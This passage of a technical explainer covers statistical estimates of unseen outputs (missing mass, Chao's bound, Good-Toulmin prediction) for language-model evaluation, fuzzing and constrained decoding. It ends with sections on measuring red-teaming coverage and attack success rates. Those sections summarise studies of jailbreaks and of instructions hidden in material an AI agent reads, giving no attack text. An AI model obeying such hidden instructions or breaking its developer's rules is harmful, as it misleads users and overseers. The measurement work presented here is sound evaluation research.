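The mass coverage is therefore about 75%. To see why this works, take one draw out of the sample and check whether the other 999 contain the same output. They don't if that output appeared only once, so a quarter of the draws are new relative to the rest. In symbols, output i with probability pᵢ appears exactly once with probability n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, and so

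average of f₁/n = Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the average missing mass after n − 1 draws, because each output adds pᵢ if all those draws miss it. On average, the estimate exceeds the missing mass after n draws by at most 1/n.

Similar reasoning applies to outputs already seen. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives the general formula, in which the outputs seen exactly k times have a total probability of about (k + 1) × fₖ₊₁ / n. Since 60 outputs were seen twice in 1,000 draws, the 250 outputs seen once have a total probability of about 2 × 60 / 1,000 = 12%, although they make up 25% of the sample. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to cases with too few observations to rely on. If a tester wants every case seen at least twice, about 37% of future draws will not meet that requirement, with 25% being unseen outputs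 and 12% outputs seen only once.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, state a bound on the error that holds for every distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|missing mass − f₁/n| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/δ) / n)

At 95% confidence and 1,000 draws, this bound allows an error of 16 percentage points, so the missing mass lies between 9% and 41%. Guaranteeing an error of one point would take about 257,000 draws. The typical error is much smaller. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) gives a mean squared error of about (2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)) / n, so the standard error here is 1.75 points. Even for the least favourable distribution, it is about 2.5 points.

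Lee and Böhme used a search program to find a better estimator than Good-Turing for each sample. The estimators it found had a mean squared error roughly 80% as large as Good-Turing's, about the improvement one would expect from 25% more draws.

### A lower bound on the number of outputs

Anne Chao's 1984 estimate of the number of distinct outputs also uses f₂:

distinct outputs ≥ 400 + f₁² / (2f₂) = 400 + 250² / 120 ≈ 921

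Suppose that all the rare outputs are equally probable and that each appears λ times on average in n draws. The numbers of outputs seen zero, one and two times are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The sample gives λ = 2f₂/f₁ = 0.48, so the number of unseen outputs is 250/0.48, or about 521. If the rare outputs have different probabilities, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the expected number of unseen outputs can only be larger. (The exact version multiplies the added term by (n − 1)/n, which changes the result by about half an output.)

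Count coverage is therefore at most about 400/921, or 43%. But the usual variance formula gives Chao's estimate a standard error of about 97. The lower end of its 95% interval is about 763 outputs, which would mean a count coverage of 52%.

The sample gives no upper limit on the number of valid outputs. There could be a million more with a total probability of 0.0001. A sample of 1,000 draws would miss all of them 90% of the time, so the tester would usually compute the same estimate of 921, although the true count coverage would be 0.04%. Only outside information can rule this out, such as an exact count from an automaton or a known minimum probability for every output. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which estimates unseen species in music collections, uses Chao's method partly because its estimates are conservative.

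The 75% and the 43% differ because the sampler favours some outputs. The 150 outputs seen at least twice hold about 63% of the probability, while the 521 or more unseen outputs share 25%. A tester can report the 25% as an estimate of the missing mass, but can report count coverage only as "at most about 43%", because the total of 921 outputs is a minimum.

### Predicting further draws

A tester deciding whether to continue needs to know how many new outputs another batch would contain. Good and Toulmin answered this in 1956 for a batch of t × n further draws:

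expected new outputs ≈ t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

For 100 more draws in the example, t is 0.1 and the formula gives 25 − 0.6, or about 24 new outputs. Chao's estimate of 521 unseen outputs assumes unlimited sampling. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) shows that Chao's method overestimates the number of new outputs in a short batch.

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) describes a classic example from the 1940s, when the naturalist Corbet had trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Another two years of trapping would be as long as the first period, so t is 1, and the sum 118 − 74 + 44 − … over the first fifteen counts predicts 75 new species.

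For four more years, t is 2, and the powers of t make the later terms dominate the sum. The same fifteen counts give 8,388 new species, and stopping after the fourteenth gives −188,220. The smoothed Good-Turing estimator avoids this by shrinking the later terms. It multiplies the term for fₛ by the probability of at least s successes in k trials, each with success probability 1/(t + 1). This is equivalent to cutting the sum off at a random point and averaging over the cut-offs, so errors of opposite sign largely cancel. With k = 8, the butterfly prediction for four more years becomes 136.

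Smoothing extends the range only slowly. Up to t = 1, the unsmoothed formula is already within a factor of two of the best possible worst-case error, according to *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026). Beyond that, *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) proves that the best achievable typical error, as a fraction of the new draws, is about

n^(−1/(t + 1))

apart from logarithmic factors. For 1,000 draws this is 3% at t = 1, 10% at t = 2 and 32% at t = 5. At t = 9 it reaches 50%, which a tester could match by always guessing that half the new draws will bring new outputs. To keep the error at 10%, one can look ahead to t = 2 with 1,000 draws, t = 3 with 10,000 and t = 5 with a million. Orlitsky and colleagues likewise prove that the reliable range grows only with the logarithm of n.

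These are worst cases, and real data may be easier. The practical test is to hide part of the sample, predict it from the rest, and compare the two, though success at t = 3 is little evidence of success at t = 100.

### How many theorems a model could name

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used the smoothed estimator to ask how much language models know but have not yet stated. They sent each of nine models the same prompt 30,000 times, asking for 20 mathematical theorems each time. A program checked the names against Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki and treated two names as the same theorem if they led to the same page. The researchers then extrapolated to t = 100, a hundred times as many further queries. These are some of their results:

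| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share already named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but its estimated total is lower. Because of such reversals, Li and colleagues argue that model rankings should include unseen knowledge.

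The evidence for the totals is weaker than for the counts. In tests on hidden data, the predictions closely matched the truth, but only up to t = 3. At t = 100, the worst-case error for 600,000 draws is about 88% of the new draws, so the theory doesn't support the totals either. The researchers chose t = 100 because the estimates level off near t = 80, but with a fixed k the formula levels off for any data. With k = 8, it approaches 8f₁ − 28f₂ + 56f₃ − … as t grows, so the plateau is not evidence that a model has run out of theorems.

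The totals also apply only to the prompt used. Clearer instructions and a request for 20 theorems instead of 10 raised both the observed and the estimated numbers, as did a higher temperature. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could surely name more than 201 theorems, but it named only 120 because it kept repeating the same famous ones. Li and colleagues add that a model can name a theorem without understanding it.

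### How many meanings ten answers imply

Samples are often far smaller. To judge how uncertain a model is, developers may ask it the same question ten times and see how many different meanings the answers have. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, estimate how many meanings the model could give in total. A second model groups the answers, placing two in the same group if each implies the other. If k is now the number of meanings seen, the basic estimate is

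number of meanings ≈ k / (1 − f₁/n)

If ten answers contain five meanings, and three of those meanings appear only once, the formula gives 5/0.7, or about 7. It divides by mass coverage when it should divide by count coverage, and the two are equal only if all meanings are equally probable. In the earlier example, it would give 533 outputs instead of at least 921. It also fails when all ten answers differ in meaning, because the denominator is zero.

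With ten answers, often no meaning appears exactly twice, so f₂ is zero and Chao's formula is undefined. A common variant replaces f₁²/(2f₂) with f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), which is always defined. McCabe and colleagues instead use a second estimate, computed from how strongly the answers in each pair imply each other, whenever it is larger than Chao's estimate or the basic formula fails.

They couldn't check their estimate of the number of meanings directly, because nobody knows the true number. Instead, they used it to correct an estimate of entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over meanings, and compared the result with a reference value from 100 answers. The test covered five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and question set, the squared error was 1.04 without a correction, 0.70 with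 Good and Turing's coverage estimate and 0.51 with the combined method. The reference value may be too low, since 100 answers can also miss meanings.

The estimated number of meanings was also among the best signals that an answer was wrong. But it measures variety rather than error, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets the lowest possible estimate.

### When to stop testing a program

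The same question arises in fuzzing, on a much larger scale. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and each path through the program as a species. The missing mass is the probability that the next input takes a path no earlier input took. A tester can set a limit for this probability, such as one in a hundred million, estimate how many more inputs it will take to get there, and stop the campaign when it reaches the limit. At the time, Google's fuzzing service ran about ten trillion inputs a day and gave each project roughly the same budget, although some campaigns stopped making progress within hours.

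Böhme tested the estimators on six security-critical programs with the fuzzer AFL, for a combined 8.2 months of running time. He reports that the estimators had reasonably low bias and high precision, and that both improved as the campaigns went on.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if a campaign has found no error, the estimate also gives an upper bound on the probability that the next input exposes one, because an error would count as a new species. But for independent inputs, the simpler 3/n bound is usually tighter. After 1,000 draws without a failure, it is 0.3%, while f₁/n in the running example is 25%. The missing mass is more useful for unfamiliar behaviour that no checker would flag as an error.

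### Dependent draws, changing samplers and merged outputs

All these estimates assume independent draws, and a prompt that forbids repeats breaks that assumption. If a tester uses such a prompt to draw 16 of the 17 valid five-bit strings, each of those 16 has appeared exactly once, so the estimated missing mass, f₁/n, is 100% although only one string is left. If a program logs every response twice, no output appears exactly once, and the estimate is zero however much is missing.

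Weaker dependence between draws is easy to overlook. In the theorem study, a model writing a list of 20 theorems avoids those it has already listed, so the sample holds 30,000 independent lists rather than 600,000 independent theorems. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* reports a related problem with samples grouped by run and prompt wording. Early draws come from only some of the runs and wordings, so a curve of missing mass against the number of draws can mislead. A tester checking a prediction on hidden data should therefore keep whole lists or runs together.

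The sampler must also stay the same. AFL keeps inputs that reach new paths and mutates them further, so its distribution changes with every discovery. Suppose 9,900 inputs based on an old file produce no paths that occur only once. The fuzzer then finds a new file, and the next 100 inputs produce 40 such paths. Over the whole campaign, f₁/n is 0.4%, but over the last 100 inputs it is 40%, which is much closer to the chance that the next input finds something new. Böhme found that the estimators still worked reasonably well with AFL, but a tester should compare the estimate for the whole campaign with one for its most recent inputs.

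Masking raises a similar issue, because an estimate from masked draws applies to the masked sampler rather than the conditional target. In the 21-bit example, most runs of 500 masked draws contain only the all-zero string, so the estimated missing mass is zero. That is close to the true value for the masked sampler, 0.1%, but the true value for the conditional target is 99.9%. A tester can usually correct for the change of sampler by summing the ratio of target probability to sampling probability over the outputs seen once and dividing by n. The correction fails in these runs because no output appears exactly once.

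The rule for when two outputs count as the same can matter more than the choice of estimator. Suppose a reviewer of the 1,000 draws finds that 200 of the 250 outputs seen once are rewordings of the 90 most frequent ones. Merging them changes every result:

| | Before merging | After merging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct outputs seen | 400 | 200 |
| Seen once | 250 | 50 |
| Seen twice | 60 | 60 |
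| Missing mass | 25% | 5% |
| Chao's lower bound | 921 | 221 |
| Count coverage, at most | 43% | 91% |

The draws are the same in both columns. The rule for what belongs in the count has a similar effect. When Li and colleagues also accepted lemmas, laws, formulas and similar results, GPT-4o's estimated total rose from 1,189 to 2,410, and the share it had already named fell from 59% to 40%. A tester should fix both rules before looking at the results. They should also check by hand a sample of the outputs that appeared only once, since a few mistaken splits there can change the estimate most.

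## Reporting validity and coverage in evaluations and red-teaming

People act on the claims in a test report. Those claims depend on estimates, but also on decisions that we cannot check with any estimator, starting with the choice of constraint.

### When the checker and the rule disagree

A checker can accept a wrong output or reject a right one. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) studied both errors in masks for program code. They call a mask unsound if it allows outputs that break the real rule, and incomplete if it blocks outputs that obey it.

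Their first case is TypeScript, a programming language whose compiler checks that a program uses each value according to its type. The mask has its own type checker, which has to check unfinished programs and doesn't support some features, such as calls to functions defined later in the program. Without the mask, the small model Gemma-2-2B generated 4,770 programs for 159 programming problems, and 4,231 of them (88.7%) compiled. The mask's checker rejected 982 of the programs that compiled, so a tester who used it in place of the compiler would recognise only 3,249 valid programs and estimate the valid mass at about 68%.

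Enforcing an incomplete rule also changes what the model writes. In one example, a correct program used the function isPalindrome before defining it further down. Under the mask, the model could not complete that name after "is", so it wrote isNaN, an existing function that tests something else. The resulting program compiled but gave wrong answers. At a low temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the problems without the mask and 72.3% with it.

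The second case is TOML, a format for configuration files. The mask enforced a complete grammar, which allows every valid document but doesn't exclude conflicting definitions of the same key. Of 1,000 documents that Qwen-2.5-32B wrote without the mask, 102 were invalid, 66 of them because of conflicting keys. With the mask, 6.6% were still invalid.

The researchers then made the grammar incomplete by forbidding the optional space before each equals sign. For Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B, the share of documents that exactly matched the reference fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, because 97% of its outputs hit the time or length limit. Nearly all the finished outputs were valid, so a validity rate that excluded the unfinished ones would be close to 100%.

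Evaluators can look for the checker's errors in two small samples before the main test. They can run the checker on outputs known to be right to see how many it wrongly rejects. They can also give some of the outputs it accepts to a stricter test or a human expert to see how many are wrong. The report should include both error rates beside the estimate.

### Which constraints the software supports

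Masking software may also reject a constraint altogether or enforce only part of it. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, tested six masking frameworks on thousands of real JSON schemas. In their work, coverage is the share of schemas that a framework handles, and they define three versions:

- Declared coverage counts a schema if the framework accepts it without an error.
- Empirical coverage counts it if the output generated under the mask passes a separate validator.
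- True coverage counts it if the mask allows exactly the outputs that the schema allows.

The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. Suppose one framework accepts 900 of 1,000 schemas and produces a valid output for 810 of them. Its compliance rate is 90% and its empirical coverage is 81%. Another framework accepts only 400 of the 1,000 and produces a valid output for 392. Its compliance rate is 98%, but its empirical coverage is only 39%. Geng and colleagues found the second pattern in the commercial services, which supported few schema features but enforced those reliably.

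The estimates in earlier sections depend on true coverage, but testing can't establish it because a schema usually allows infinitely many documents. Empirical coverage is measured from a single output per schema, generated by a small model that always chose the most probable token. If a schema allows three status values and the mask allows only one, the output is still valid and the schema counts as covered. A mask that is too loose also passes if that one output happens to be valid.

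Leaving out the rejected schemas can also distort comparisons, because frameworks that reject difficult schemas run only on the easier ones, which take less time. Geng and colleagues therefore compared speed only on schemas that all the frameworks could handle. Comparisons of validity rates should also be limited to schemas that all the frameworks can handle.

### Sampling evenly from a description of the tests

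A constraint can also define the test set. *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* (Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis, 2022) introduced a tool that takes a regular expression for all the answers of interest. The tool converts the expression into an automaton over tokens and goes through the matching strings in order of probability or at random.

One of their examples is a question about George Washington's date of birth. In a multiple-choice test with four dates, a model may find the answer from the year alone. A free-form answer may be hard to grade, such as "a farm". A regular expression for month, day and year matches every date and nothing else. GPT-2 XL ranked July 4, 1732 first among all these dates and had the correct date, February 22, 1732, in its top ten.

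Checking strings from most to least probable finds the model's most likely mistakes quickly, but these strings are not a random sample, so their failure rate can't be used to estimate the rate for the rest of the set. Checking strings in random order can give a confidence interval for the failure rate of the whole set if every string has the same chance of selection.

As with the balanced brackets, choosing evenly at every branch of the automaton doesn't give each listed case the same chance of being drawn, so the program must weight the branches by the backward count. The resulting failure rate counts each listed case once, so it doesn't measure how often users will encounter a failure.

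Evaluators also need to decide which token spellings of a string to count. Kuchnik and colleagues found that about 3% of GPT-2's unprompted random outputs used a non-standard token sequence, so a test that allows only standard ones misses part of the model's behaviour. *Replicating ReLM Results* (2025) describes the same two ways of traversing the automaton. BEAVER also searches by probability, but it returns certified bounds on the valid mass.

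### What red-teaming papers count as covered

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model break its developer's rules. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the model misbehaved. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that 66 reported this rate and at most 12 reported any measure of diversity.

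Papers that do report coverage usually divide possible failures into units and count some of them. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses safety policies as units. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses threat categories, such as data theft or misuse of tools. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) classifies ways of hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which also tests agents, combines risk categories with attack strategies.

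| Source | Unit | A unit counts as covered if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues | 14 safety policies | More than 10% of the prompts generated for it succeed and are distinct |
| Wei and colleagues | 6 threat categories | At least one prompt scores above a detector's threshold |
| Damianakis and Psounis | 34 techniques | At least one attempt succeeds |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Pairs of 9 risk categories and 12 strategies | The pair occurs among the successful samples |

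All four definitions count successes, so the score tends to rise when the model gets worse. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that higher coverage can mean either a better testing method or a less safe model. With identical prompts, they report 64.3% coverage for two Llama 3.1 models and 78.6% for models from the Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. A policy also counts as uncovered even if 9% of thousands of prompts succeed.

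Damianakis and Psounis tried all 34 techniques on both target models. At least one attempt succeeded for 31 techniques on Qwen3.6-35B, but for only 9 on Claude Haiku 5.5. The Claude test used 97 scenarios instead of 949 and a stricter labelling rule, so differences in robustness alone don't explain the gap. Readers could easily take a coverage of 9/34 to mean that nobody had tested the other 25 techniques.

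If a single success is enough to count a category as covered, false alarms can also make categories appear covered. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and 200 prompts per category, a perfectly safe model would have at least one apparent success in a given category 87% of the time. Such a measure therefore needs validated failures, which Wei and colleagues report in all six of their categories.

A report should therefore give both the share of units tested with a stated number of draws, which measures test effort, and the share in which a failure occurred, which describes the model. For Claude Haiku 5.5, these would be 34/34 and 9/34.

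The second number is comparable between testing methods only if they use the same grouping rule and similar sample sizes. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as distinct only if its overlap in word pairs with every earlier success is below one third. Damianakis and Psounis label all successes with the same procedure, which ignores the technique the attacker intended. They also compare methods at 98 successes each. At that size, their own method averages 22.9 techniques and the next best averages 20.4.

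### When attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of attack success rates are meaningless. Each rate estimates an underlying probability, so comparing two rates makes sense only if the two probabilities correspond to the same question and both tests measure them accurately.

Red-teaming comparisons often allow a different number of tries for each method. One published comparison reported attack success rates of 0.89 for one method and 0.31 for another. The first figure came from picking the most harmful-looking of 392 answers to each request, and the second from a single answer. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

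Two models can have the same single-answer success rate but very different rates over many tries. Suppose two of ten requests always succeed on one model and the others never do, while on another model each of the ten succeeds 20% of the time. Both have a single-answer rate of 20%. After 50 tries per request, the share of requests that have succeeded at least once is still 20% for the first model but nearly 100% for the second. A report should therefore state the number of tries and, if possible, give the success rate for each request.

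A high success rate in red-teaming is poor evidence that a model is unsafe if few of the test requests ask for something the developer's policy clearly forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten test requests that another study had listed as forbidden political activities. They judged that answering would clearly violate the developer's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would not violate it in two.

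Finally, the judge makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, d the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then

expected reported rate = d × α + f × (1 − α)

In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two models both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The expected reported rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. These figures correspond to d = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the first model, and d = 0.90 and f = 0.30 for the second. A tester who has measured d and f separately for each model can solve for the true rate:

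α = (reported rate − f) / (d − f)

Both models then get 0.5. The same correction works for the valid mass when the checker is imperfect. In the TypeScript example, d is 3,249/4,231, or 0.768. If f is close to 0, dividing the 68% by 0.768 recovers the original 88.7%.

### A test with no failures

Suppose a developer lists 40 categories of harmful request. The testers choose 20 of them, draw 150 random prompts for each from a large fixed pool, and collect one answer per prompt. None of the 3,000 answers is a failure. The campaign tested half the categories, but its coverage is 0% under the four definitions above.

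For one category chosen in advance, the zero-hit bound gives a failure rate of at most 1 − 0.05^(1/150) = 2.0% with 95% confidence. A claim about all 20 categories at once has 20 chances to be wrong, so each bound may fail only 0.25% of the time. It becomes 1 − 0.0025^(1/150) = 3.9%. The same data support several other statements:

| Claim about the failure rate | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- |
| One tested category, named in advance | 2.0% |
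| Every one of the 20 tested categories | 3.9% |
| Average of the 20 tested categories, equally weighted | 0.1% |
| Any untested category | 100% |
| Average of all 40 categories, equally weighted | 50% |

The 0.1% is the most favorable figure and the easiest to misread. If 90% of real requests in the tested categories fall into one category, the bound on the failure rate users encounter is 1.8%.

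The results don't support any conclusion about the other 20 categories, because the testers chose which ones to test. If they had picked the 20 at random, they could have said with 95% confidence that at most four of the 40 categories have failure rates of 5% or more. If there were five such categories, all five would end up in the untested half only 2.4% of the time.

The bounds also hold only if the draws are independent. If the 150 answers came from only 15 prompts with ten answers each, and answers to the same prompt nearly always agreed, the sample would give about as much information as 15 independent draws. The bound for one category would then be 18% instead of 2.0%. Even with independent draws, a judge that misses a fifth of all failures would raise the bound from 2.0% to 2.5%.

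These figures do not apply to adaptive attackers, who choose each request based on the previous answers instead of drawing from the testers' pool. Users who do not adapt can still find failures by trying many times. If the true failure rate in a category were 2.0%, a user who made 150 random attempts would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Checklist for the report

| Item | What to state | In the example |
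| --- | --- | --- |
| Denominator | The full set that the percentage refers to, and the rule that defines it | 40 listed categories, of which 20 tested |
| Sampler | Where the prompts and outputs come from, with the model version, sampling settings and any mask | Random prompts from a fixed pool, one unmasked answer each, at the settings used in deployment |
| Grouping rule | What counts as the same output, category or failure, who decides, and how often the checker or judge is wrong | Categories fixed before the test, one judge for all answers, error rates measured by hand |
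| Draws | The number per unit, how far they are independent, and all timeouts and discarded outputs | 150 independent draws in each of 20 categories, none discarded |
| Interval | The confidence level, and whether it holds for one unit, all units at once or an average | 95%: at most 2.0% for one category, 3.9% for all 20 at once |
| Untested part | Units without draws, the missing mass within tested units if relevant, and users or attackers whom the sampler doesn't represent | 20 categories, and all adaptive attackers |
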